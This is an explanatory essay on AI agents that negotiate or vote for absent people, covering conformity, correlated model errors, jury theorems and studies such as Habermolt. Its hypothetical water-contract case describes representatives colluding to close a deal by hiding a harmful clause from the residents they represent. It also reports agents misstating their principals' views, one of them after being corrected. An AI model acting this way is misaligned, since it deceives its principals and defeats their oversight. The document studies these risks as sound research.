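# Deliberation among AI Representatives: Collusive Agreement against Human Interests and the Protection of Dissent

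## What AI representatives are and why their agreement can mislead

An AI representative is an AI agent that states positions, negotiates or votes in place of a particular person or group, called its principal. The agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. For example, people who have no time for a meeting could each tell an agent what they want, and the agents would discuss the matter and produce a vote or an agreed text.

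Agreement among many representatives is sometimes strong evidence that a decision is good. But the agents may also share a mistake, follow one another, or work together against the people they represent, and these problems may not be visible in the vote count.

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar et al., 2025) defines representation as making an absent person's preferences present in a decision through a proxy. It tests representatives by comparing each person's expected payoff when the real people take part with their expected payoff when agents fill some or all of the seats. The representatives are good if these payoffs match, even under the decision procedure and payoffs that produce the largest gap. An agent can therefore pass even if it phrases everything differently from its principal, the person it represents. The test would be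 hard to run in a real town, because principals send agents to avoid taking part themselves. It also measures only fidelity, so a representative can pass even if it falls for a bad plan, as long as its principal would have fallen for it too.

An AI adviser only recommends a decision to a person, who still decides. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, note that people already use AI this way in fields such as medicine, law and education, and now consult several systems side by side. An AI mediator drafts common positions for people who take part in the deliberation themselves. In the procedure Jarrett and colleagues use as a case study, three to five people each write an opinion on a question such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. A language model turns the opinions into a draft consensus statement, each person criticises the draft, and the model revises it.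 The participants never see one another's texts.

These roles differ in when a person can still say no. Someone can ignore an adviser or, in a mediated group, object to the draft. But once a representative has voted, its principal can't say no unless the rules let the principal overrule it.

### What deliberation adds to a vote

Voting alone can make a group more accurate than its members. If eleven people each have a 70 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 92 percent of the time. Tsuchiya and Baba call the mechanism error cancellation, in which random errors in different directions offset one another. They add that people who choose among several opinions rarely do better than a simple average.

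Discussion can spread knowledge among voters, which counting votes cannot do. If one resident of a town knows that the pipes under her street burst every winter, a ballot lets that knowledge affect only her own vote, but in a discussion she can tell the others, who may then change theirs. In *Beyond Fiasco*, a review of research on group decisions, Aldag and Fuller (1993) list the benefits people commonly assume a well-functioning group provides, including a wide variety of perspectives, more information about the alternatives, more reliable decisions and a dampening of biases.

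All of this depends on independence. Advice from several sources helps most when the sources are uncorrelated, and a discussion can only pool what its members separately know. Talking spreads that information, but it also makes people less independent.

### Eleven votes to accept

Eleven residents of a small town must accept or reject an operator's plan to run the town's water supply. Each resident tells their own AI representative what they care about, such as low bills, clean water, or no digging on the high street in summer. The representatives read the plan, discuss it, and vote unanimously to accept it.

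The representatives may all agree because the plan is good. In that case, each has checked it against its own principal's wishes and found terms the principal would be happy with. Their unanimity then reflects good evidence, and the residents should sign.

The representatives may also agree because they run on the same model, or on models with similar training data or instructions. Suppose the contract contains a clause that lets the operator pass on any rise in its costs, and the model they share tends to misread such clauses. Then the eleven agents would misread it even if they had never communicated.

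In the case of conformity, some representatives noticed the clause on a first reading. But most of the others had already backed the plan by the time these representatives spoke, and they switched to the majority's position because the majority held it.

The remaining possibility is collusion, in which the representatives cooperate in a way that benefits them, or some objective they share, but harms their principals. Perhaps training rewarded them for closing deals, and all eleven now pursue a signed contract whatever its terms. They all noticed the clause but leave it out of the summaries they send their principals.

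In each case the residents receive the same tally of eleven to nothing. They cannot tell which case occurred by asking for reasons, because a language model can produce fluent reasons for accepting in all of them. A transcript of the discussion may not be enough either, because a representative that changes position after hearing a good argument can say the same things as one that changes position after seeing where the majority stands.

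But the tally's strength as evidence depends almost entirely on what caused it. Suppose a resident initially thinks the plan is equally likely to be good or bad, and each representative has a 70 percent chance of being right when it does judge the plan.

| How the eleven votes came about | Chance of eleven "accept" votes if the plan is good | Chance if the plan is bad | Odds that the plan is good, after the vote |
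|---|---|---|---|
| Each representative judges independently | about 2% | about 0.0002% | about 11,000 to 1 |
| All have one origin and make one judgment | 70% | 30% | 2.3 to 1 |
| The first speaker judges and ten follow | 70% | 30% | 2.3 to 1 |
| All eleven collude to pass the plan | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1, as before |

The numbers are invented and the cases extreme; real agents will mostly fall somewhere between full independence and none. In the top row, independent representatives of that accuracy would be unanimous only about one time in fifty, even when the plan is good. If each were right 98 percent of the time, they would all vote to accept a good plan in four cases out of five. Good evidence therefore tends to produce eleven-to-nothing votes on easy questions, but on a hard question such a vote should make people a little suspicious. A resident often cannot tell how hard the question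 is, which was part of the reason for sending a representative.

### Collusion among the multi-agent risks

The Cooperative AI Foundation report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination means that agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In the town, representatives that all want cheap and reliable water might back different plans until the deadline passes. Conflict means that agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when the representatives of uphill and downhill households block each other over who pays for the pumps. Collusion means that agents cooperate when people did not want them to. Everybody would notice the first two failures because the town would be left without a decision, but collusion would produce a signed contract and look like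 success from the outside.

Collusion has no universal definition, but economists mostly use the word for cooperation between rivals who ought to compete, such as firms that fix prices. Hammond and colleagues also include agents whose interests never clashed and who are jointly misaligned, meaning that they work well together towards something their principals do not want. The eleven deal-closing representatives are an example. Collusion also does not require a conspiracy in the ordinary sense, since even simple pricing software, which hardly has intentions at all, appears able to collude. They cite a study of German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28 percent in markets with two competitors, and Hammond and colleagues take the results as a strong sign that the algorithms had adapted their strategies to collude.

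Common origin and conformity fit the scheme less neatly. Besides the three failures, the report describes seven risk factors that can lead to any of them. One factor, network effects, includes "homogeneity and correlated failures", which is the common-origin case. The report's overview of risks has no entry for conformity; the nearest is error propagation, also under network effects. Hammond and colleagues observe in a footnote that two agents' decisions can become correlated through explicit communication or through a common cause. An observer who knows only that the representatives vote alike therefore cannot tell collusion from shared training.

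### Two human precedents

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the best-known experiments on conformity. Seven to nine male students sat in a room and announced in turn which of three lines matched a standard line in length. The wrong lines were off by at least three quarters of an inch, and people who did the task without pressure made mistakes less than 1 percent of the time. But all the students except one were working with the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer. The remaining student had to contradict them in public or go along. The 123 students put in that position went along in 36.8 percent of their answers on those rounds. About a quarter of them never did, and some did nearly every time.

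Like the residents, each of those students faced a unanimous group without knowing why it agreed. The others were colluding, and Asch had them answer correctly now and then so that the student would not suspect it. In interviews, Asch found several reasons why students yielded. Some decided that they must be wrong and the others right, which psychologists call informational conformity. Others thought their disagreement revealed a defect in themselves and tried to hide it, which is closer to normative conformity, going along in order to be accepted. Many suspected that the others were just following the first speaker, but went along anyway.

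Asch then varied the size and unanimity of the majority. Students erred 3.6 percent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 percent against two and 31.8 percent against three, but fifteen opponents had no more effect than three. Unanimity mattered a great deal. One partner who answered truthfully cut errors to a fourth, and even a lone dissenter whose answers were worse than the majority's brought them down to 9 percent. When the partner joined the majority after six rounds, the student's errors rose to about the level of someone who had faced a unanimous group all along.

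The effect has held up reasonably well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the line task in Bern and found an error rate of 33 percent, or 25 percent when correct answers earned money. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 strict replications, which found an average error rate of 25 percent. In their own study, conformity on political statements, which resemble a water contract more than line lengths do, was 38 percent. In an older experiment they review, with only 90 participants, payment reduced conformity on an easy task but increased it on a difficult one. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists present their field, objects that the usual account of Asch's experiment leaves out the roughly 68 percent of answers on the critical rounds that were independent. That seems fair, and Asch himself warned against too gloomy a reading.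 He did not object to consensus, but thought a productive one needs each person to "contribute independently out of his experience and insight".

Groupthink is the more famous precedent but the weaker one. According to the Yale Alumni Magazine, the Yale psychologist Irving Janis read about the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-sponsored landing in Cuba in 1961, and wondered how Kennedy and his advisers could have fallen for such a poor plan. In *Group think*, he used the word for a search for agreement so dominant in a close-knit group that it overrides realistic appraisal. In his model, groupthink occurs only in cohesive groups, and isolation, a partial leader, members of similar background and ideology, and stress all add to the risk. The symptoms include self-censorship, pressure on dissenters and an illusion of unanimity. The group then decides badly, considering few alternatives and making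 no plan for failure.

The groupthink model has little evidence behind it, even though it can read like a description of eleven similar agents in a closed channel. Aldag and Fuller point out that its early support came almost entirely from retrospective case studies. Janis concentrated on five American foreign-policy crises, among them the Bay of Pigs, Vietnam and the Cuban missile crisis, and sorted them by whether he found signs of groupthink. Anyone who already knows that a decision ended badly will find it easy to see self-censorship in the discussions that led to it. Jeanne Longley and Dean Pruitt, quoted in a McGraw Hill textbook, objected that a theory should not be "a grab-bag of phenomena" that happened to go together in six cases.

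Laboratory tests gave groupthink theory little support. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, groups whose leader pressed for their own solution and for unanimity suggested fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts, but cohesion, which is central to the theory, had no such effect. Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the model's predictions in 2000. Two were supported, and seven had significant results in the opposite direction, as Aldag (2022) recounts in *Groupthink*.

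Aldag accepts that groups can rely too heavily on agreement, but he complains that psychologists knew this before Janis. Richard Schanck had written in the 1930s about "pluralistic ignorance", in which each member who dislikes the favoured option believes that nobody else does, and so keeps quiet. Six of the eleven representatives could each have read the water contract and concluded that it should be rejected, and the vote could still have been eleven to nothing in favour.

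## How AI representatives are built and how their positions become one decision

An AI representative turns what it knows about one person into a position, and a procedure then combines everyone's positions into one decision. Either step can go wrong. The eleven representatives in the town might state views that their principals do not hold, or the procedure might drop views that the representatives stated correctly.

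### Proxies for citizens and shareholders

People proposed such representatives well before anyone could build good ones. Grandi (2018), in *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, argued for "voting avatars", programs that would debate and vote on behalf of each citizen. He hoped they would solve low turnout. For example, only 8 percent of eligible residents took part when Madrid held an online vote on renovating one of its main squares.

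Grandi's paper includes a short story about a citizen named Sylvia and the avatar that represents her. The avatar learns from the votes she casts herself every month, from her emails and social media, and from conversations with her whenever it has made a bad decision. One night she notices that it has suggested voting against extra visas for refugees from Mars, because she had looked at some dubious sources out of curiosity a few days earlier. She corrects it in a five-minute conversation, so the arrangement works because she checks its suggestions. The avatar also consults "influential avatars" before it settles on a vote, so even in this hopeful story the representatives partly follow one another.

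César Hidalgo's "augmented democracy" (2019) would give each citizen a digital twin that takes part on their behalf. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) lists it among several proposals that came before the technology needed to carry them out. It also cites a 2024 paper by Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, in which representatives built on language models predicted people's policy choices better than those people's political orientation did.

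Company votes may be an easier place to start using AI representatives. Many small investors own shares through mutual funds, whose managers vote for them. In a pilot programme, the asset manager Vanguard let investors choose a voting policy, and 2 percent of those eligible did. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir et al., 2025) proposes that a language model use what each investor has said about their values to estimate the probability that they would support a given proposal. The fund would multiply each probability by the investor's share of the fund and add up the results.

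They leave open whether the fund should first round each probability to a yes or a no, and that choice can decide the vote. Suppose one investor owns 60 percent of a fund, and the model estimates a 45 percent chance that she supports a climate proposal. Another investor owns the other 40 percent and has a 90 percent chance of supporting it. The weighted support is 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 63 percent, so the proposal passes. With rounding, the larger investor counts as a no, and the proposal fails with 40 percent support.

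Fulay and colleagues also hope that better models will predict how an investor would vote after studying the question. This would make a representative much harder to correct, since any disagreement with the investor could be blamed on her not having studied enough. They suggest asking the investor to validate such predictions, which would help, but their proposal is needed because investors lack the time for this kind of work.

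### Faithful to the outcome

Jarrett and colleagues consider a representative faithful if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with the real person taking part. They compare outcomes, and not only how closely the representative's statements match the person's, because small differences can compound over several rounds.

They then tried to build representatives for the consensus-finding procedure, in which people criticise an AI mediator's draft. Using records of 1,662 sessions with British participants, they fine-tuned (further trained) language models to write each participant's critique. When these representatives replaced one participant or the whole group, the mediator's revised statement was worth about as much to the participants as the one based on their real critiques. Models without the extra training did clearly worse. These results are estimates from another model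 that predicts how much each participant would agree with a statement, and no participant confirmed them.

In one worrying example, a participant supported a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The larger fine-tuned model, with 30 billion parameters, included the warning in its critique. The smaller one, with one billion, just agreed with the draft and praised it for capturing the nuances. Although this is only one critique, it misrepresented the participant by omitting exactly the part of their view that differed from the consensus.

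The outcome test might not catch this. Jarrett and colleagues observed that the mediator tended to disregard outlying critiques, so replacing a single person's critique changed the final statement by about the same amount whichever model wrote the replacement. If a procedure ignores lone objections, a representative can drop its principal's objection without changing the outcome. Requiring outcomes to match even under the least favourable procedure guards against this in principle, since some procedures do give weight to a lone objection. The experiment, however, used only one mediator.

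Jarrett and colleagues meant their representatives for simulations, such as testing a voting procedure before using it with people. They warned against substituting them for human accountability and noted that the representatives were not trained to be factual or transparent.

### Habermolt, step by step

By May 2026, a public website was letting agents act for absent people. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how the site works and what happened on it. At the time of writing, the site had 159 agents, which had submitted 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations.

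A user first chats with an agent, which asks one question at a time and saves what it judges important in a plain text document, its memory. The agent takes this memory into every deliberation. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those it considers its memory sufficient for. The user need not be present or know that the agent has joined. If the user instead sends the agent to a particular deliberation, it first interviews them about the topic.

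The agent then writes an opinion of two to four sentences. The instructions require it to start with a clear claim and forbid "however" and other hedges. If the memory gives no clear signal on the topic, the agent must say that it has no clear position.

After that, the agents read one another's opinions. An agent that finds an important position missing can write a candidate statement, which should express common ground for the whole group. Every agent ranks all the candidates according to its principal's values, and a voting rule picks a winner from the rankings. Like the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, Habermolt produces a single consensus statement. The agents never converse, so they deliberate only in a thin sense.

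The result stays open because users can edit their agent's memory, opinion, ranking and statements at any time, and the platform recounts after each edit. When an agent adds a statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking, so for a while the count includes rankings of the statement from agents that have not yet considered it. Since users are mostly absent, a weekly email shows each of them one action their agent took. A language model picks the action that seems most likely to misrepresent them.

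### Counting the rankings

Habermolt picks the winner with the Schulze method, which compares the candidate statements in pairs. Suppose the town's eleven representatives rank three statements about the water supply: keep bills low (Bills), replace the oldest pipes (Pipes), and allow no digging on the high street in summer (Summer). Five rank them Bills, Pipes, Summer; four rank them Pipes, Summer, Bills; and two rank them Summer, Bills, Pipes.

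Bills beats Pipes by 7 to 4, and Pipes beats Summer by 9 to 2. But Summer beats Bills by 6 to 5, so every statement loses to another one. If one statement had beaten both of the others, it would have won.

The Schulze method breaks the circle by also counting indirect wins. Bills beats Pipes and Pipes beats Summer, which makes a chain of wins from Bills to Summer. A chain is as strong as its weakest win, here the 7 votes for Bills over Pipes. For each pair of statements, the method finds the strongest chain in each direction and ranks the statement with the stronger chain higher.

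| Pair | Strongest chain for one | Strongest chain for the other | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and Pipes | Bills, Pipes: 7 | Pipes, Summer, Bills: 6 | Bills |
| Bills and Summer | Bills, Pipes, Summer: 7 | Summer, Bills: 6 | Bills |
| Pipes and Summer | Pipes, Summer: 9 | Summer, Bills, Pipes: 6 | Pipes |

Bills wins, even though six of the eleven representatives preferred Summer to it. The method in effect overrules the narrowest of the three majorities, which is probably the least bad option when majority preferences form a circle.

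Rankings record the order of preferences but not their strength. Four representatives put Bills last, and the count is the same whether their principals mildly dislike the statement or strongly oppose it. Habermolt does show users how the agents ranked each candidate, so someone who looks beyond the winning statement can see the disagreement.

### Opinions that sound alike

Opinions that the agents wrote on their own ("autonomous" opinions) resembled one another more than opinions that followed an interview on the topic. Low and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity. Software turns each text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning and compares the lists, and texts that mean the same thing score close to 1. Within a deliberation, the average similarity was 0.745 for autonomous opinions and 0.649 for opinions that followed topic interviews. In the most extreme case, 36 of the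 54 autonomous opinions in a deliberation began with "Technical safety governance is".

This suggests misrepresentation but doesn't show it. Nobody asked the 54 users what they thought, and people who sign up for a site like this may in fact agree about technical safety governance. Low and colleagues argue that differences between users alone cannot explain a marked gap in diversity. That seems too strong, because only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and people who complete an interview about a subject may well hold more distinctive views on it.

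Still, 36 people would be very unlikely to open with the same four words, so the phrase most likely came from the model. Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar to one another (0.747). This suggests correlated errors, mistakes that agents share because of how they were trained, rather than a quirk of one model. Agents with longer memories, meaning more text about their user, gave opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like the others.

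A simple model shows how this could happen even if every agent does its best. In Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, the position a representative states is on average a mixture of its principal's preference and the language model's prior, which is its guess about people in general:

stated position = λ × principal's preference + (1 − λ) × prior

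The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the principal reveals more. Revealing information takes time and effort, so nobody reveals everything.

Suppose two residents want to spend 90 and 80 percent of the water budget on new pipes, and the model's prior is 50 percent. If each resident reveals enough for their view to get a weight of one quarter, with the rest on the prior, their representatives will propose 60 and 57.5 percent. Those proposals average just under 59 percent, while the residents' preferences average 85. The prior has moved both proposals towards a figure that neither resident holds and narrowed the gap between them from 10 points to 2.5.

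Chen and colleagues then ask how much people would choose to reveal. Two people on opposite sides of the model's prior reveal more, because each has to stop the other from pulling the decision away. People on the same side tend to rely on each other's effort and reveal less. When people disagree, their representatives therefore come closest to the decision they would have made themselves, while a group of like-minded residents may get a decision that reflects the model's prior more than their shared view. The analysis covers only two people whose preferences fit on a single line, and it assumes they know the prior, which real users mostly don't. But it accounts for the Habermolt pattern in which opinions spread out after a topic interview.

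### Statements that everyone can accept

Low and colleagues also tested the quality of the winning statements. For ten deliberations, they compared Habermolt's procedure with nine other ways of producing a statement. Two language models served as judges. Each read an agent's profile and opinion, then decided whether that agent's principal would feel better represented by the statement or by a baseline that a single model call had written from all the opinions. Each also rated how actionable the statement was, from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (something like a drafted law).

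| How the statement came about | Preferred to baseline (GPT judge / Claude judge) | Actionability (GPT judge / Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank, Schulze method picks | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model call with instructions to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| One model call, baseline | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Most disagreeable statement in a pool | 13% / 11% | 1.9 / 1.2 |

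They conclude that a statement can be representative or actionable, but no method did best at both. A statement that every agent recognises has to stay close to what they already share, so it tends to be generic. The rubric's example of a statement that scores 2 is "AI systems should be transparent and accountable". In the town, the equivalent would be a declaration that water should be clean and affordable, which would easily get eleven votes but leave the contract undecided.

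The evidence for this trade-off is weaker than it sounds. The GPT judge rated the specific statement as representing people badly, but the Claude judge preferred it to the baseline 87 percent of the time, close to the 93 percent for Habermolt's. Both judges are language models, and their ratings are only estimates of what users would say. A different formula applied to the same rankings gave nearly the same scores as the Schulze method, so the choice of voting rule probably matters much less than who writes the statements and with what instructions.

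The disagreeable statements came from an attempt to avoid bland consensus. A model rated how easily someone could disagree with each statement in a pool, and the method selected the highest-rated. The results represented few people and were not even specific, so this is evidently a poor way to write a consensus. But the result is no reason to think that dissenting statements are worthless, because a score that counts how many agents prefer a statement will be low for any minority position, including a correct one.

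### Corrections that rarely come

Of 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent on the platform, 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked, but either way the safeguard against misrepresentation was hardly used. Sylvia's evening chat with her avatar seems to be the exception. Correcting an agent's memory doesn't change its earlier contributions, so the more active the agent has been, the more the user has to fix by hand.

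The corrections that users did make are the clearest evidence of misrepresentation on Habermolt. Low and colleagues examined 12 cases in which a user told the agent what it had got wrong. Some users toned down claims that were stronger than their own views, for example by changing a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Such overstatement is roughly what one would expect from agents instructed not to hedge. Others wanted to add a position that their agent had left out. In one case, a user objected to an opinion in favour of world government by pointing to the failure of Soviet central planning. The agent conceded the historical point in its rewrite but kept the conclusion, and the user gave up.

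Some agents misstated their principals' views, and at least one kept doing so after a correction. How often this happens is unknown. About half of the corrections followed an email that flagged suspicious-looking actions for users to review.

### Agents that agreed as soon as they could

Anthis and colleagues, at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, let their representatives talk to one another. In their first experiment, groups of five agents drew up rules for governing swarms of AI agents. Each agent represented a persona, a character that a language model invented and played. The agent interviewed its persona and then sent one message per round. After every round, another agent, the Policy Writer, drafted a policy of three to ten rules. It could end the discussion after any round from the fifth to the twentieth, once it judged that another round would change nothing.

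All 1,000 discussions ended after the fifth round. By then the agents had agreed, although they were instructed not to simply endorse the draft early on.

The early agreement could be a sign that agents gave up their principals' positions, but there are more innocent explanations. A list of up to ten rules has room for nearly everyone's favourite. The personas also seem to have wanted much the same things. A persona found the rule it most wanted in its own group's policy in 90 percent of cases, but it also found that rule in the policy of a group where it had no representative in 69 percent. Of the 1,000 policies, 916 required human approval for some kind of action. Language models wrote the personas, represented them and judged the results, so the early agreement may have more to do with simulated people than with representation.

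It is also not evidence of collusion. Neither this study nor Habermolt gave the agents a goal that conflicted with their principals' interests or found agents cooperating at their principals' expense.

### Who gets a larger share of the budget

To get real disagreement, Anthis and colleagues switched to budgets. The agents divided 100 percent among four priorities, so more for one meant less for another. On privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data.

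A persona's influence was measured by how close the final budget came to its own. If a persona wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the group settled on 25 percent for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15 percentage points. Half their sum is 20, and subtracting that from 100 gives a similarity of 80 percent.

Across 5,947 deliberations, a persona had more influence if it told its agent to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Stating exact percentages also increased influence. Asking for exaggerated figures did too, but less than asking for honest ones. Agents that spoke later in the round had more influence. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those built on the four other models, and those built on Mistral Large had the least. It made no significant difference whether an agent argued from logic and evidence or with simple appeals to emotion.

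In a repeat of the experiment with Google's Gemini models, a group's budget was on average 75.0 percent similar to the budget of a persona with an agent in the group, and 68.8 percent similar to that of a persona without one. Having a representative therefore increased similarity by about 6 points. Exact percentages added 2.5 points, and each additional ten words per message added 0.36. At that rate, lengthening messages from 5 words to 100 would add more than 3 points, over half the gain from having a representative.

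These agents may all have stated their principals' preferences correctly, but the result shows that those preferences carried unequal weight, which can harm the person who loses out as much as misrepresentation can. A resident with a polite, brief representative gets less of what she wants than a neighbour whose agent is long-winded and stubborn. If everyone learns to use such agents, the advantage may disappear, leaving long discussions among uncooperative agents. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, but they have not tested this limit.

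### What 746 people thought of it

Anthis and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, 746 of whom passed the attention check. Each person tried three processes in random order: discussing a budget with four AI agents, sending an AI representative into such a discussion, and being interviewed by a single AI system that wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for sending a representative and 6.1 for the single system. Ratings of the procedure's fairness did not differ significantly between taking part directly and sending a representative.

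In the paper's headline result, representatives closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct participation, as measured by a questionnaire after each process. On the ten-point ratings, which participants gave at the end with all three processes in mind, representatives closed a little over half of the gap. Direct participation required a person to keep up with four chatbots by typing, which some found difficult. When asked to compare a representative with a discussion among humans, participants split evenly.

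Most participants said that their agent had represented them accurately and had not said things they wouldn't say. This is evidence against widespread misrepresentation, and it is better evidence than the similarity of opinions on Habermolt because the principals judged their own agents. However, the participants had just given an interview on the topic, whereas Habermolt's autonomous agents work without one. They were also dividing money among four named priorities, where a wrong position is easy to spot.

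Some participants complained less about what their agent said than about how readily it gave way, which a question about accuracy would miss. One wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." People whose agents had instructions to be less cooperative liked being represented more, relative to speaking for themselves, than the average participant did.

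## Why copies of similar models agree without coordinating

The town's eleven representatives run on one model or on several similar ones, so they can all misjudge the water contract in the same way, even if each reports its principal's wishes correctly and none gives way to the others. Researchers can measure, at least roughly, how independent such judgments are.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that all voters have the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of each other. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the (odd) number of voters grows, and the probability approaches 1.

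If each of the eleven representatives is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time. With 101 representatives, it would be right about 98 percent of the time.

Keeping voters apart does not make them independent in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the votes of people who vote in secret and never meet still have common causes, such as the same evidence, the same concepts, or the same hot room. If one voter gets the answer wrong, the others probably do too. For representatives built on language models, shared training data and instructions are obvious common causes.

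Shared evidence can by itself limit how reliable a group is. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) gives the example of an innocent person's hair that the wind has blown to a crime scene. Adding jurors makes the majority better at interpreting the evidence, but it doesn't make the evidence less misleading. Dietrich and List prove that the majority's reliability approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and goes no higher. So if there is a 10 percent chance that the operator's plan is misleading about the pipes, representatives who know only the plan can't be more than 90 percent reliable, however many there are and even if they all agree. The same limit would apply to eleven human engineers who had only the plan.

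According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), when one model is asked many times, the vote converges on the answer it gives most often, so the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which that answer is correct. On the other questions, more votes make a correct result less likely. For example, if a confusing clause leaves each representative with a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority of eleven is right only 25 percent of the time.

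### What a unanimous vote proves

For independent advisers, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the chance that a unanimous verdict is right as

1 / (1 + (q/p)^K)

where K is the number of advisers, p is each one's chance of being right, and q is 1 − p. For eleven representatives with p = 0.6, this comes to about 99 percent. Their unanimity would be excellent evidence, but it would also be rare, occurring about once in 270 votes.

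Now suppose the representatives judge independently only half the time. The other half, the model they share makes a single judgment, which is right 60 percent of the time, and all eleven repeat it. The residents can't tell which has happened. The two kinds of unanimous vote then have these probabilities:

- unanimous and right: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6^11 ≈ 0.302
- unanimous and wrong: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4^11 ≈ 0.200

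A unanimous verdict has a 0.302 / (0.302 + 0.200), or about 60 percent, chance of being right. Ten of the eleven votes add almost no information, because more than 99 percent of the unanimous verdicts come from copying.

| Vote | Chance the majority is right, always independent | Chance the majority is right, copying half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 0 | 99% | 60% |
| 10 to 1 | 97% | 97% |
| 8 to 3 | 88% | 88% |
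| 6 to 5 | 60% | 60% |

With copying, a unanimous vote is no more reliable than a vote of six to five, and a vote of ten to one is far more reliable than either. The copies in the example never disagree, so any dissent proves that the representatives judged for themselves. Real models are less consistent, so one agent's objection is not enough reason to trust a decision more. Even if the representatives copied a common judgment only once in a hundred votes, a unanimous verdict would be right only about 70 percent of the time.

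Honest unanimity is rare, so the town can treat one unanimous vote after another as a warning sign, even if it never learns which votes were right. Sasahara and colleagues call a shortage of disagreement a "dissent deficit". They count a panel as visibly split if at least two advisers are on each side, and by their formula eleven independent representatives, each 60 percent accurate, would split this way 97 percent of the time. Easy questions also produce unanimous votes, so the town would first have to rule those out.

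### The effective number of independent voices

A simpler summary is the effective number of independent voices:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of representatives and r is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if knowing one representative's mistakes doesn't help you predict another's, and 1 if they always go wrong together. Independent errors partly cancel, so the share of correct votes doesn't vary much from one question to the next. Correlation makes it vary more, and the formula gives the number of independent voters whose share of correct votes would vary as much.

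Copying half the time produces a correlation of 0.5, so the eleven representatives count as 11 / (1 + 10 × 0.5), or about 1.8 independent voices. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) similarly translates models in which voters follow an opinion leader into standard measures of correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, even a million representatives would count as no more than two voices, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation.

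In the copying example, the majority is right about 68 percent of the time, nearly as often as five independent representatives would be, so the effective number should not be read as a headcount. An average correlation also doesn't show whether the shared errors are spread thinly across many questions or concentrated in a few that everyone gets wrong. This difference greatly affects the value of a unanimous vote.

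### How often different models make the same mistake

Language models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models and another 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random guessing.

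Random guessing is a weak baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than others and people choose them too. Errors in the answer key would also inflate the figures, because two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as making the same mistake. A tempting wrong option does the same harm to a majority vote whatever makes it tempting. Voting works best when wrong answers are spread across several options, because the right answer can then win even with less than half the votes.

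Two models made more similar mistakes if they shared a developer or an architecture (the basic design of the network). Pairs of accurate models also made more similar mistakes than pairs of weak ones, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for developer and other features. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

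They also simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 percent got no interviews. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit, and some firms will have drawn the same model, so correlated errors can't account for the whole difference.

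Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked more closely at the effect of accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are often right, so their measure, CAPA, removes the agreement one would expect by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two independent models that are each right 70 percent of the time on four-option questions would agree on 52 percent of them. They would both be right on 49 percent and would choose the same wrong option on another 3 percent. If they actually agree on 76 percent, CAPA is 0.24 / 0.48, or 0.5. (The full measure also takes into account how much probability each model gives to every option.)

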